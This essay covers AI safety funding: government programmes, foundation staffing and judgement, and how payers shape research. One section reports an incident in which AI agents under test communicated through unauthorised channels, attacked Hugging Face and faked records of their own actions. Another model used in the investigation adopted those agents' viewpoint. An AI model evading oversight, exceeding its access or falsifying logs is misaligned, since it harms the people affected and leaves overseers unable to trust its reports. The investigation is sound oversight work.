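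DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities what they could offer. Some alignment researchers are keen too. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the programme as a way to get alignment research into government and military systems.

### Speed

The Alignment Project partly bears out governments' reputation for slowness, but it was no slower than a comparable private programme. Applications closed on 10 September 2025. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* promised decisions between 5 and 19 November. The institute did not announce the awards until 20 February 2026, though it may have told the winners earlier. The announcement came just over five months after the deadline, almost exactly as long as SFF took in 2026. Coefficient needed six weeks for Resolution, but SFF is the fairer comparison because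 it also ran an open call.

The institute's payment terms are a bigger handicap. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers have reported on their progress. A university can easily wait, but a new nonprofit with no savings may not be able to meet its first payroll. Lead applicants also need an employment contract with a host organisation, although the institute tries to find hosts for independent researchers.

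AI Forge has moved more slowly. DARPA planned to launch the forum in summer 2026, but in late October DARPA's *AI Forge* still said the programme "will establish" it. In the same months, Coefficient launched Project Tailwind and committed hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Political direction

Public funding depends on the priorities of whoever is in office. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute also lost the word "safety" from its name when it became CAISI. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026) reports that CAISI received $55 million for the 2026 financial year, its largest budget yet, along with 17 tasks from the Trump administration's AI plan. Political changes that researchers don't control can therefore raise funding as well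 as cut it.

Democratic control is supposed to work this way, and people who ask for it have to accept results they dislike. A critic who wants more research on discrimination would currently get more of it from Humanity AI than from either government. AI Forge is also only indirectly accountable to voters. Companies and security agencies drew up its agenda, and they have little reason to ask whether the military should use these systems at all.

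Public programmes can also stop without much explanation. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer. By August the AI Security Institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The American government's shared computing service for researchers is also vulnerable because Congress has still not made it permanent. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that the service has supported more than 800 projects since January 2024, with help from over 25 private partners.

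### Company money in a public programme

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund, in a grant that the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer. OpenAI says the money did not influence the selection and only paid for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. This claim is convincing for this round because OpenAI joined in February, months after applications closed and after the judging, so it had little opportunity to steer the selection.

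The rules allow funders more influence if they join earlier. Each coalition member may score applications by its own criteria. The institute decides publication restrictions case by case, depending on the funder and the project, and tells applicants to check before they release results. That may be harmless for a government grant, but a researcher whose findings embarrass a corporate funder would want a firmer promise of freedom to publish.

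The advisory board's members include a Google DeepMind researcher, the head of Redwood Research, and Zico Kolter, whom OpenAI appointed to its board in 2024. Bengio is also a member, and his nonprofit won a grant. The institute says it takes conflicts of interest into account during selection, and nothing suggests that the board picked the winners. Still, this government programme has the same kind of conflict as SFF's advisory panel.

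The institute also tests AI companies' models, and it advertises its "priority access to top models" when recruiting staff. It therefore depends on the companies for access and now for some of its grant money. Even if no official ever softens a report, the companies could make the institute's work harder by withdrawing both.

AI Forge is deliberately less independent. Companies helped choose its research questions and will have a place in the forum that funds the research. DARPA tells them that taking part will add to their credibility on national security and let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future systems. A developer that helps design the checks on its own products has a conflict of interest. In return, university researchers may get access to frontier models and computing power that no public budget for safety research could buy.

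A government that wants companies' money without their influence could make them pay. Britain already does this in finance, where the Financial Conduct Authority charges the firms it regulates to cover its costs. A similar levy on AI developers would fund public research, and no company could threaten to withhold its money over results it disliked. Publicly funded researchers would still need the companies' permission to study unreleased models, unless the law also required companies to give them access.

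## Whether foundations understand the research they pay for

A levy on AI developers would raise money for safety research, but someone would still have to decide which research to fund. Foundations make many of these decisions now, and critics say they lack the knowledge to make them well. Their complaint is that foundations have too few technical staff, that the staff they have misjudge research, and that good projects go unfunded as a result. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, since a team of any size might choose well or badly, and a good project might get nothing because nobody had time to read the proposal.

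### What general foundations know about AI

The broadest evidence on staff comes from a survey of American foundations, most of which have nothing to do with AI safety. The Center for Effective Philanthropy (2025), which studies and advises foundations, sent the survey to the leaders of 768 foundations that each give away at least $5 million a year, and 215 replied. It asked them how many of their staff had a solid understanding of AI and its uses. The leaders of 451 nonprofits answered the same question in a parallel survey.

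| Staff with a solid understanding of AI | Foundations | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 17% |
| A few | 49% | 45% |
| Some | 29% | 27% |
| Most | 9% | 6% |
| All | 0% | 1% |

Nearly two-thirds of the foundations had few or no staff who understood AI well. This may be less serious than it sounds, because half of the foundations had nine employees or fewer, and a foundation where three of nine people understand a subject can probably handle the occasional grant in it. The nonprofits gave almost the same answers, so foundations seem to know about as much as the groups they fund.

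The leaders rated their employees' knowledge, and nobody tested it. The sample wasn't random, although the center's *As AI Use Proliferates in the Social Sector* calls the survey "nationally representative". The foundations that replied were similar in size and region to those that didn't, but leaders interested in AI may have been more willing to answer, in which case the true level of knowledge is lower.

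The larger problem is that the survey was about AI in general, and mainly about charities' use of it. Most of the foundations fund education, health or human services. An employee who can help a food bank choose software may be unable to judge whether a new method for detecting deception in a model is likely to work. The survey is good evidence that general foundations would need help if they moved into AI safety, but it provides almost no evidence about the specialist funders that now pay for most of the research.

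One reason for the gap, according to *Building on the Bright Spots* (Goldfarb, 2025), is that foundations have hired people for their knowledge of a subject such as education, not for technical skill. It lists exceptions, including the Gates and Patrick J. McGovern foundations.

Even funders with some experience of AI look for help judging proposals. The nonprofit Project Evident interviewed 34 American funders that had paid for at least one AI tool, most of them among the country's largest. According to Future of Good's *Funders are receiving more AI proposals* (2025), 59% of the programme officers relied on in-house expertise to judge AI proposals, and 68% asked outside experts. Corporate funders could borrow engineers from the parent company. The Siegel Family Endowment, which has no parent company, looks for knowledgeable people who will give it an hour, often unpaid. An hour might be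 enough to spot a bad plan for a chatbot, but judging a new research agenda in alignment would take much longer.

### Open Philanthropy's technical team

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the funder whose technical knowledge matters most. For years it had very few people working on technical research grants:

| Period | Who handled technical grants |
|---|---|
| From 2015 | Daniel Dewey |
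| By about 2019 | Dewey and Catherine Olsson |
| 2020 to 2021 | Dewey, Olsson and Nick Beckstead, who led the team, with half of Asya Bergal's time |
| After all three left in 2021 | Holden Karnofsky for large grants and Bergal for smaller ones, with nobody in overall charge |
| From late 2022 | Ajeya Cotra |

Cotra spent her first months on emergency grants to researchers who had lost their funding when FTX collapsed. By the middle of 2023 she was still the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on technical research grants, with one colleague due to join in October. She had put off open calls for proposals because she couldn't have kept up with the applications. She was also wary of funding new organisations, especially those with young founders. Such grants are complicated, and nobody senior had found time to work out a policy.

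This history strongly supports the claim that there were too few technical staff, but how much harm the shortage did is less clear. Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million in technical grants in 2022 and about the same in the first nine months or so of 2023. Both figures were well above those of earlier years, when the team was larger. She thought more staff could readily double the total, so the shortage probably did hold grants back, but staff numbers were clearly not the only thing that determined the amount granted.

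Redwood Research is some evidence against the critics. Smith notes that OpenAI called on the group after the Hugging Face attack. Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who was not a machine-learning researcher, handled the grants to Redwood himself while the technical programme had no leader. This shows that a generalist can sometimes recognise a good group early, though one success picked out afterwards doesn't prove that expertise is unnecessary.

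Peter Favaloro, who later set up a second technical team at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had limited its technical giving too much for a year or two. The shortage arose partly because the foundation struggled to hire people with the right skills. Favaloro's first recruits were junior, so the team gained working hours faster than it gained experienced judgement. Cotra has since left. METR's *Ajeya Cotra*, a staff profile, says she led the technical programme in 2024, worked on strategy for Coefficient's AI giving in 2025, and now studies the risk of losing control of AI systems.

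### Money for each member of staff

Coefficient now has far more people. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused grant teams, out of 119 who work on grants for all causes. The 43 include people who work on policy and training, and there is no separate count for technical research.

If those 43 people commit $1 billion this year, they will average about $23 million each. Cotra was handling roughly $25 million a year when she described her team as severely short of staff. Coefficient's hiring has roughly kept pace with its budget, so the money per grantmaker has barely fallen.

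The number of grants may be a better measure of grantmakers' workload than the number of dollars. A $160 million grant needs more investigation than a $1 million one, but far less than 160 times as much. By November, Coefficient's public database listed 75 grants for 2026 from its main AI fund, or fewer than two for each of the 43 people. The database is incomplete, so the real number is higher, but the average grantmaker evidently still has more time for each decision than the dollar figures suggest. Coefficient also uses some of that time to encourage grantees to come back with bigger plans, which it describes with pride in its September post.

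Manifund's estimates of full-time staff allow a rough comparison with other funders. Its figure for Coefficient is 75 rather than 43 because it includes a share of the operations, communications and partnerships staff.

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Full-time staff on AI safety | Giving per member of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $250M | 3 | $83M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40M | 1 | $40M |
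| Coefficient Giving | $1B | 75 | $13M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200M | 18 | $11M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20M | 2 | $10M |
| Macroscopic | $100M | 11 | $9M |
| Astralis Foundation | $100M | 12 | $8M |

The table leaves out SFF and Lightcone Commons because part-time evaluators do most of their judging. A very high figure suggests that a funder's staff have too much research to assess themselves, though a low one doesn't mean that they understand research, since they could all be fundraisers. The OpenAI Foundation's three people, however capable, can't personally examine $250 million of research in detail, so they must rely on outside advice, make a few very large grants, or hire quickly.

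### Grantmakers who join the OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is hiring, and some of its recruits come from other funders. Michael Belinsky, who led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, left for the Foundation in July 2026. By November, Schmidt's website still listed no successor, and Schmidt had announced no winners from two calls for safety research that it was due to decide that summer. Manifund does not link the delay to Belinsky's departure, and it may have another cause. But Schmidt has only about two people working on AI safety, so losing the programme's leader must have been hard to absorb.

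Jacob Trefethen moved from Coefficient to run the Foundation's work on curing diseases. He had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants, according to OpenAI. Coefficient lost an experienced grantmaker, but the move took nobody away from AI safety. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said that the two organisations compare notes, The Next Web reports.

The OpenAI Foundation does have people with deep knowledge of AI. Wojciech Zaremba, who runs its AI resilience team, co-founded OpenAI. The Foundation has also announced that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, has joined its board. A board member can ask good questions about strategy but doesn't usually read every proposal. In November the Foundation was still advertising for a programme officer to work on the safety of AI models, the job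 that most needs Christiano's kind of knowledge.

When one funder recruits from another, the number of people who can judge safety research stays the same. The Foundation may still put a good grantmaker to better use, because it has much more money to allocate than Schmidt does. The hire does harm if the old employer can't find a replacement and its grants stop.

### The dispute over evaluation research

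Evidence that foundation staff misjudge research is harder to find than evidence that foundations have too few staff. The most detailed attempt to check Open Philanthropy's judgment was in late 2024, when an outside analyst spent a few hours sorting the technical grants in its public database by subject. The database listed $28 million in such grants for the year so far, of which about $19 million (68%) had gone to evaluations and to benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models).

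The analyst worried that better measurement would show exactly when a dangerous system had arrived without making it safer. The remaining $9 million was split between work aimed more directly at making systems safe, such as interpretability and value alignment, and forecasting, training and other subjects. By the analyst's count, technical grants for everything except evaluation had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

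The count is rough because the analyst classified most grants from their names alone. It also doesn't match Cotra's figures. An 80% fall to $9 million implies a 2022 total of about $45 million excluding evaluation, but Cotra put all of that year's technical grants at about $25 million. A fall from her figure to $9 million would be about 64%. The two must have defined technical research differently, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

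A member of Open Philanthropy's staff replied beneath the analysis and agreed with most of it. Much of the money had come from a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. The staff member added that two months of the year remained and that some approved grants weren't on the website yet, and also defended the choice of subject, arguing that if an evaluation shows that a model can do something dangerous, and that newer models are getting better at it, companies and governments may become willing to pay for safeguards they would otherwise have skipped. Another reader pointed out that grants to train new researchers came largely from a different budget.

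This was mainly a disagreement about strategy, and people with excellent technical knowledge take both sides. The funder can point out that Cybench is used to test new models before their release. The analyst could reply that nobody knows how many releases such tests have changed.

The staff shortage may also have influenced the choice. A small team can compare a hundred benchmark proposals fairly easily because they resemble one another, but a specialist may need to spend days on each proposal in alignment theory. In 2023 Cotra was trying to hire a specialist in a field such as interpretability or alignment theory. Coefficient's priorities have changed since then. Its 2026 grant to Resolution, which works largely on theory, is nearly six times the whole $28 million.

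### Whether good projects went unfunded

Favaloro's account gives some reason to doubt the claim that good projects went unfunded. He wrote that when Open Philanthropy tried to find out what it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" technical projects turned up. If he is right, additional grantmakers would not have found many more projects to fund immediately.

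But a funder that isn't inviting applications should expect to find few finished ones. A researcher with a good idea and a secure job has little reason to spend a month on a budget and hiring plan nobody has asked for. Cotra's decision to delay open calls, however sensible, may have contributed to the scarcity that Favaloro found. His standard also excludes promising ideas that researchers needed help to develop.

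Coefficient's later search for founders suggests that it now holds something like this view. The main harm of having a small team was therefore probably that some projects never started, rather than that excellent proposals went unread. That harm is also the hardest to measure.

### Too many researchers and too few political experts

Another critic, the director of the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued in 2025 that the main safety funders employed too many researchers. Several of those funders had turned down the group's applications. He complained that the people judging political work had little experience of politics, and that none of them had learned grantmaking at a traditional foundation.

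He went through the public career histories of AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund. He found one person with clear experience of political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little experience. He counted a borderline case as half an expert and a little experience as 15% of one:

1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5

The same method gave a count of 19 people with a background in research, almost four for every political expert. He also estimated that the field had three researchers for every advocate working on AI governance in the United States. He concluded that grantmakers were favouring people like themselves.

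The numbers are suggestive but can't show which came first. A foundation with good reasons to prefer research will hire people who know about research, which would produce the same pattern. He also chose the weights of a half and 15% himself, and public profiles can leave out relevant experience. He had an obvious interest in the answer, though this doesn't make his count wrong. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, and Longview advertised for a specialist in AI policy that June, so both funders evidently saw some need for this kind of knowledge.

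His complaint about procedure is stronger. In its rejection letter, Open Philanthropy praised his group's policy ideas but expressed doubts about its "political aptitudes" and lobbying record. It gave no scores and didn't explain what record would have been good enough. Open Philanthropy had few political experts, so an applicant can fairly ask how it reached that judgment. Longview said in its letter only that it had found more promising groups than its donors could support.

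He wanted funders to use written scoring rules, as he had when helping American counties award money for homelessness services. There, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many homes as it had promised and up to three for getting its clients health insurance. Independent judges assessed anything that was hard to count, and the final scores were public. Funders could still overrule the scores, but they would have to explain why.

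One grantmaker objected that groups would try to maximize their points. For example, an advocacy group that earned credit for meetings with Congress could hold many meetings with junior staff who had no influence. The director replied that funders could also score the quality of the meetings. His reply works better for advocacy than for basic research, where a surprising result may be worth more than anything in the original plan. Still, the Alignment Project scored its applicants, so written scoring is possible for safety research.

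The two complaints about expertise can both be true. A former policy researcher may know too little mathematics to judge a proposal in alignment theory and too little about Congress to judge a lobbying plan. Hiring only machine-learning experts would fix the first weakness but probably make the second worse. A funder that supports both kinds of work needs people who understand each, and some way to stop either group from deciding everything.

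### Remedies

Outside reviewers are the quickest way for a foundation to add expertise. Schmidt Sciences has an advisory board for its safety programme that includes Cotra, Stanford's Percy Liang and JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. A funder with two staff could hardly employ such people full-time. But the best-informed reviewers often work for other funders or run projects that need money. Foundations that look independent can also end up with the same opinions because they share a few advisers.

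SFF and Manifund go further and let outside experts direct money, through the S-Process and regranting respectively. Lightcone Commons also pays its evaluators. If the first round comes to $45 million, the evaluators' 2% fee would be at most $900,000, or about $60,000 on average for each of the 15 evaluators Manifund lists. Some donors pay a lower rate or none, so the real amount will be smaller. It is still enough to justify several weeks of careful reading, much more than a funder can ask of an unpaid adviser.

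Raising its staff's pay would cost a foundation little compared with its grants. If Coefficient paid each of its 43 AI grantmakers an extra $200,000 a year, it would spend $8.6 million more a year, less than 1% of what it expects to commit. That would narrow the pay gap with AI companies, but pay may not be the main obstacle. Cotra left for METR, another nonprofit, to do research herself. People who understand research well enough to judge it often prefer to do it, and a larger salary may not change that.

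A foundation can also separate the choice of problems from the choice of teams. Technical experts would list the questions that most need answers, and experienced grantmakers would then find teams to work on them and check the teams' plans, budgets and past results. AI Forge has taken the first step with its list of 15 research problems, and Coefficient starts its Project Tailwind from a list of organisations it wants to exist. The experts would spend their time on one list instead of hundreds of applications, and outsiders could criticise the list before the foundation makes any grants.

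This division works best when the problem is clear. Protecting model weights from theft is a fairly definite task, and a good grantmaker can check whether a team has done similar work. But in alignment theory, choosing the right question may be most of the research, and only another specialist can tell a promising approach from one that is elegant but won't work. A mistake in a published list can also send the whole field in the wrong direction, so foundations would still need to keep some money for people who think the list is wrong.

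### Following up rejected applicants

To find out whether better judges would choose better research, somebody has to compare the projects that foundations funded with those they turned down, because staff counts and applicants' complaints can't show this.

The Long-Term Future Fund's scoring system would suit such a study. Its managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average passed a threshold. The threshold rose from between 2.0 and 2.5 to 2.9, so an application averaging 2.7 could have been approved in one year and rejected in another. Researchers could compare what happened to applicants just above and just below the threshold, whom the fund probably considered about equally good. If the two groups later produced work of similar quality per dollar, the scores were probably of little use in predicting quality near the threshold. A comparison across the whole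 range would show whether a score of 4 predicted better work than a score of 1.

Grantmaking.ai's round offers another test, because at least 58 projects that its reviewers endorsed received no money from it. Someone could find out how many went ahead with other funding, how many shrank and how many ended. The rejections did little harm if most of the projects found another funder within a few months, but much more if good researchers gave up and took unrelated jobs.

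Measuring quality would be difficult, because a paper with many citations may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Independent experts could judge the finished work without being told which projects had received a grant, though many would recognise the authors. Funders could make it easier to compare funded and rejected projects by writing down predictions before they decide. Longview says it does this for the grants it recommends. It would learn more about its judgement if it also made predictions for the projects it rejects, and checked both sets a few years later.

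## Whether the payer shapes the research

A payer can affect which questions researchers study, which results they publish, and what they dare to say in public. Each effect needs its own evidence, because a company might choose its researchers' topics and still let them publish everything they find. Following up rejected applicants wouldn't measure any of these effects, though it would test how well funders choose.

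Counting papers can show that researchers with different payers study different things. Showing that the money caused the difference would require following the same researchers from one payer to another. Suppressed results don't appear in published papers, so finding them requires a list of the studies that were started, the contract, or testimony from people who were there. Fear of speaking out is the hardest to observe, because contented and frightened researchers both keep quiet. A confidential survey might distinguish them, as might comparing what researchers said before and after they left a payer.

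Medical researchers have measured one of these effects. A Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) found that studies of drugs and medical devices were about a third more likely to reach a favourable conclusion when industry paid for them. The reviewers could make this comparison because many teams with different sponsors had tested similar products. Few AI safety studies repeat one another in this way.

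### What companies and universities study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities. It draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers used an OpenAI model to help pick out the papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. The companies had 383 such papers and the universities 795. Most of the analysis credits each institution for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

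The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models, work that mostly happens before release. Only the universities still paid attention to ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for risks that arise once people use a product, such as persuasion, misinformation, bad medical or financial advice, and copyright infringement. They found that 4% of the companies' papers dealt with these risks, compared with 6% of the universities'. They conclude that business incentives increasingly shape what the companies study.

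Before the adjustment for shared authorship, safety and reliability made up about 15% of the companies' generative AI papers and about 12% of the universities', so the companies did not neglect safety as a whole. The companies' choice of topics probably also influences what other people study, because after the adjustment their generative AI papers had about 78 citations each, compared with about 22 for the universities' papers.

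The small gap between 4% and 6% weakens the claim that commercial pressure explains the neglect, because universities have no chatbot to protect and hardly study these risks either. The reason may be a lack of data. Researchers need to see real conversations to find out how a chatbot persuades its users, and the companies hold those conversations.

Companies do have the conversations, so their own neglect needs another explanation. Strauss and colleagues point to lawsuits, including nearly 30 over copyright, which give companies good reason not to publish evidence against themselves. But hiring could produce the same pattern without any pressure, since people who want to study discrimination may prefer universities, while those who want to train large models will probably prefer companies. The study also left out system cards, the documents in which companies describe how they tested a model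 before release, so some of the missing work may be there.

Following researchers who moved from a university to a company would help show whether companies pressure researchers to change what they study or hire people who already study the topics they prefer, though some people move because they want to change topic. The answer matters to donors because they could pay for independent work elsewhere if companies discourage their own staff from studying certain harms. If outsiders lack data, however, more grants will achieve little until the companies share it.

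The study's own funding deserves the same scrutiny. The Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for it. The last two are among the funders most concerned with AI's effects on the public, which the study found that researchers neglect. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and the funders probably just chose people who already shared their concerns. The same innocent explanation could apply to the companies' topics.

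### Academics with company money

Universities are an imperfect comparison because many academics take money from technology companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla liken the technology industry's funding of academics to the tobacco industry's. They looked at AI researchers on the computer science faculties of four leading universities. Of the 83 whose funding they could establish, 48 (58%) had received money from a large technology company at some point in their careers. The figure shows how common such funding is, but it counts a researcher who won one small fellowship ten years ago the same as one whose whole laboratory depends on a company.

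Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. About 70% of new American PhDs in AI took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies can therefore influence the field without funding academics, because students learn the methods that employers want and professors build on models that only companies can afford to train.

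### Whether grantees follow Coefficient

Foundations choose topics too. The clearest example is Open Philanthropy's call for proposals on benchmarks, which helped evaluation dominate its technical grants in 2024. The money evidently changed what the field worked on that year. It is less clear whether anyone gave up a better idea to apply, because some applicants would have wanted to build benchmarks anyway. A researcher could find out by checking how many of the winners had published on benchmarks before the call.

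When Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to make bigger plans, it suggests spending more on computing and on competitive salaries to attract the best people. Epoch AI, one of the groups it encouraged, is now receiving $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave it in the previous four. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity and adding programmes on the economics of AI. Coefficient doesn't say whether the new programmes were Epoch's idea or its own.

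Coefficient says that not every organisation should grow and that it often turns down good proposals. One of its teams is planning for transformative AI within a few years, while others hedge across longer timelines, so its staff don't all make grants on the same assumption about when it will arrive.

A foundation's job is to fund work it thinks important, and grantees can refuse the money, but Coefficient's size makes refusing difficult. A group that disagrees with a small funder can apply to another, but very few other funders could offer Epoch $68 million. A researcher planning a large project would be foolish to ignore what Coefficient wants, even if nobody there ever states a preference.

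### Results that companies hold back

The evidence that payers suppress results comes mainly from people inside the companies. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. One employee said the company had blocked research showing that Google's Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals. The employee said it had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, to avoid looking vindictive. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security weaknesses.

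OpenAI has faced a similar complaint about its research on jobs and the economy. According to WIRED in December 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham wrote when he left OpenAI that his team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and serving as the company's advocacy arm. OpenAI replied that it had expanded its economic research. Cunningham now works on METR's technical staff.

These accounts are more convincing evidence of pressure than the count of papers because the people giving them saw decisions being made. But they cover only a few cases, and outsiders cannot read the blocked papers to judge whether the company had a good reason.

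Foundations have less reason than AI companies to suppress results, since they have no product whose sales might suffer. Their staff may still dislike a finding that a programme they backed achieved nothing. Such findings would mostly come from the foundations' own reviews, which they can leave unpublished.

### What grantees and employees dare to say

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had used a contract to make departing employees promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, and the company told former employees that it would not enforce the promise.

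The evidence about foundations is much thinner. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how researchers study threats to humanity. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost collaborators and mentors in disputes about the paper. Some of these disputes were over whether funders close to effective altruism would stop supporting them and their institutions. The episode shows that some people in the field feared the funders' reaction, but not that any funder had threatened them.

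In a more recent case, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) withdrew its recommended grant to the researcher John Wentworth on 3 October 2026 because of public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF", according to Manifund. He had received an earlier Speculation Grant. Manifund doesn't describe the statements, and nothing in its account suggests that they concerned SFF or its donors. A funder can have good reasons to distance itself from someone's remarks, but grantees now know that they can lose a grant SFF has already announced because of a public statement. A cautious grantee could also interpret SFF's rule against inflaming public debate broadly.

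In 2023 Open Philanthropy also offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its staff's minds about AI. An essayist who thought the risk was exaggerated could win, but the contest didn't cover how Open Philanthropy treats its grantees. People with little to lose can criticize that treatment more easily. The director of the Center for AI Policy, for instance, published his complaints after the main funders had rejected his group.

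A confidential survey would provide much better evidence than these stories. The Center for Effective Philanthropy already surveys grantees for many foundations. Coefficient could ask the Center to survey its grantees on whether they have ever held back criticism for fear of losing funding, and could then publish the answers.

### Who paid for the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found an unauthorised way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate. METR and Redwood published a single joint report on 26 August, although *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes technical reports from two independent firms.

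METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names three investigators. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood on a contract with METR. Cotra once worked for Coefficient, which funds Redwood. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them roughly 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth. The investigators could not use the internal model responsible for most of the attack, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data.

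OpenAI had a lot of control over the questions. On 28 July METR published a list of what an outside investigation of such an incident should cover. The agreement it reached with OpenAI the next day left out three of those topics:

- whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how training had produced the behaviour.

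The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. At OpenAI's request, the investigators added a question about whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI set the period to be investigated, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI says that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and kept breaking into its systems after 13 July.

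OpenAI had less control over the answers. The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators made corrections and changed the emphasis and tone. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise in the report.

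The best evidence in this case about what researchers are willing to say comes from a footnote by METR. METR writes that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that the investigators worried about making developers less likely to invite outsiders in after future incidents. The investigators say these concerns "impacted judgment calls" while they were drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this. OpenAI had not paid METR, so a rule against taking companies' money could not have prevented the problem, which arose because METR needed access that only OpenAI could give.

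The investigators also relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, for much of the analysis because they had too much material to read. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. The investigators checked what they could, but they expect that some errors remain.

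Still, the findings did not favour OpenAI. The investigators reported that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records they examined contained small successful fakes. The original plan was for a two-day visit, but when the investigators complained in drafts that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided roughly a thousand more records.

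In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader argued that METR should have publicly withdrawn unless OpenAI let it trace how the agents' coordination began. Another reader found the comment needlessly combative but agreed with its point, and thought METR had some leverage because it had already announced the investigation. The objection is fair about the origins, because the investigators saw only one record from before 6 July. But if METR had withdrawn, the public would know almost nothing from outside investigators about the attack itself. A clearer warning on the first page about the excluded questions might have been a better compromise.

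OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says this third-party assessment informed the company's own analysis, so METR and Redwood were helping OpenAI as well as checking it. The terms were still much better than those METR once accepted. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found.

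OpenAI kept working with both groups after the report. In October, one employee from each group finished a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. METR also reviewed parts of Anthropic's August risk report. An unflattering report evidently doesn't end a group's relationship with a company, but METR has more to lose from a dispute now that so much of its work depends on invitations from AI companies.

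### The money behind METR and Redwood

Sources differ on the size of Redwood's latest grant. On 4 September, Stan (2026) reported a $36 million grant in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Five days later, Coefficient said its staff had recommended more than $70 million over two years. The $36 million is most likely the amount for one year, since two years at that rate would total $72 million. Coefficient's figure is the better one for the whole grant, but it is the amount recommended, and Coefficient doesn't say how much it has paid. An older Open Philanthropy notice, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, lists four grants to Redwood totalling $9.42 million.

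Redwood would struggle to replace the roughly $35 million a year it gets from Coefficient with money from other funders. A public quarrel with Coefficient would therefore be a serious financial risk, while offending OpenAI would not.

METR has a wider range of funders. It secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to mid-August 2026. Its named supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, Astralis and the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient isn't on the list, although METR says it has many other donors.

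METR still has to compete with AI companies for staff. Its founder, Beth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that judging the companies' safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work for them. Some of METR's staff may want such a job later, which could make them more cautious about criticizing a company, regardless of METR's funding rules.

### The rules at METR and Astralis

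METR and the Astralis Foundation both refuse money from the AI industry, but they set different limits. METR publishes its own rules, and the Astralis column is based on Manifund's account.

| Source of support | METR, which studies AI models | Astralis, which funds other groups |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Has accepted no money | Refuses money from major AI companies |
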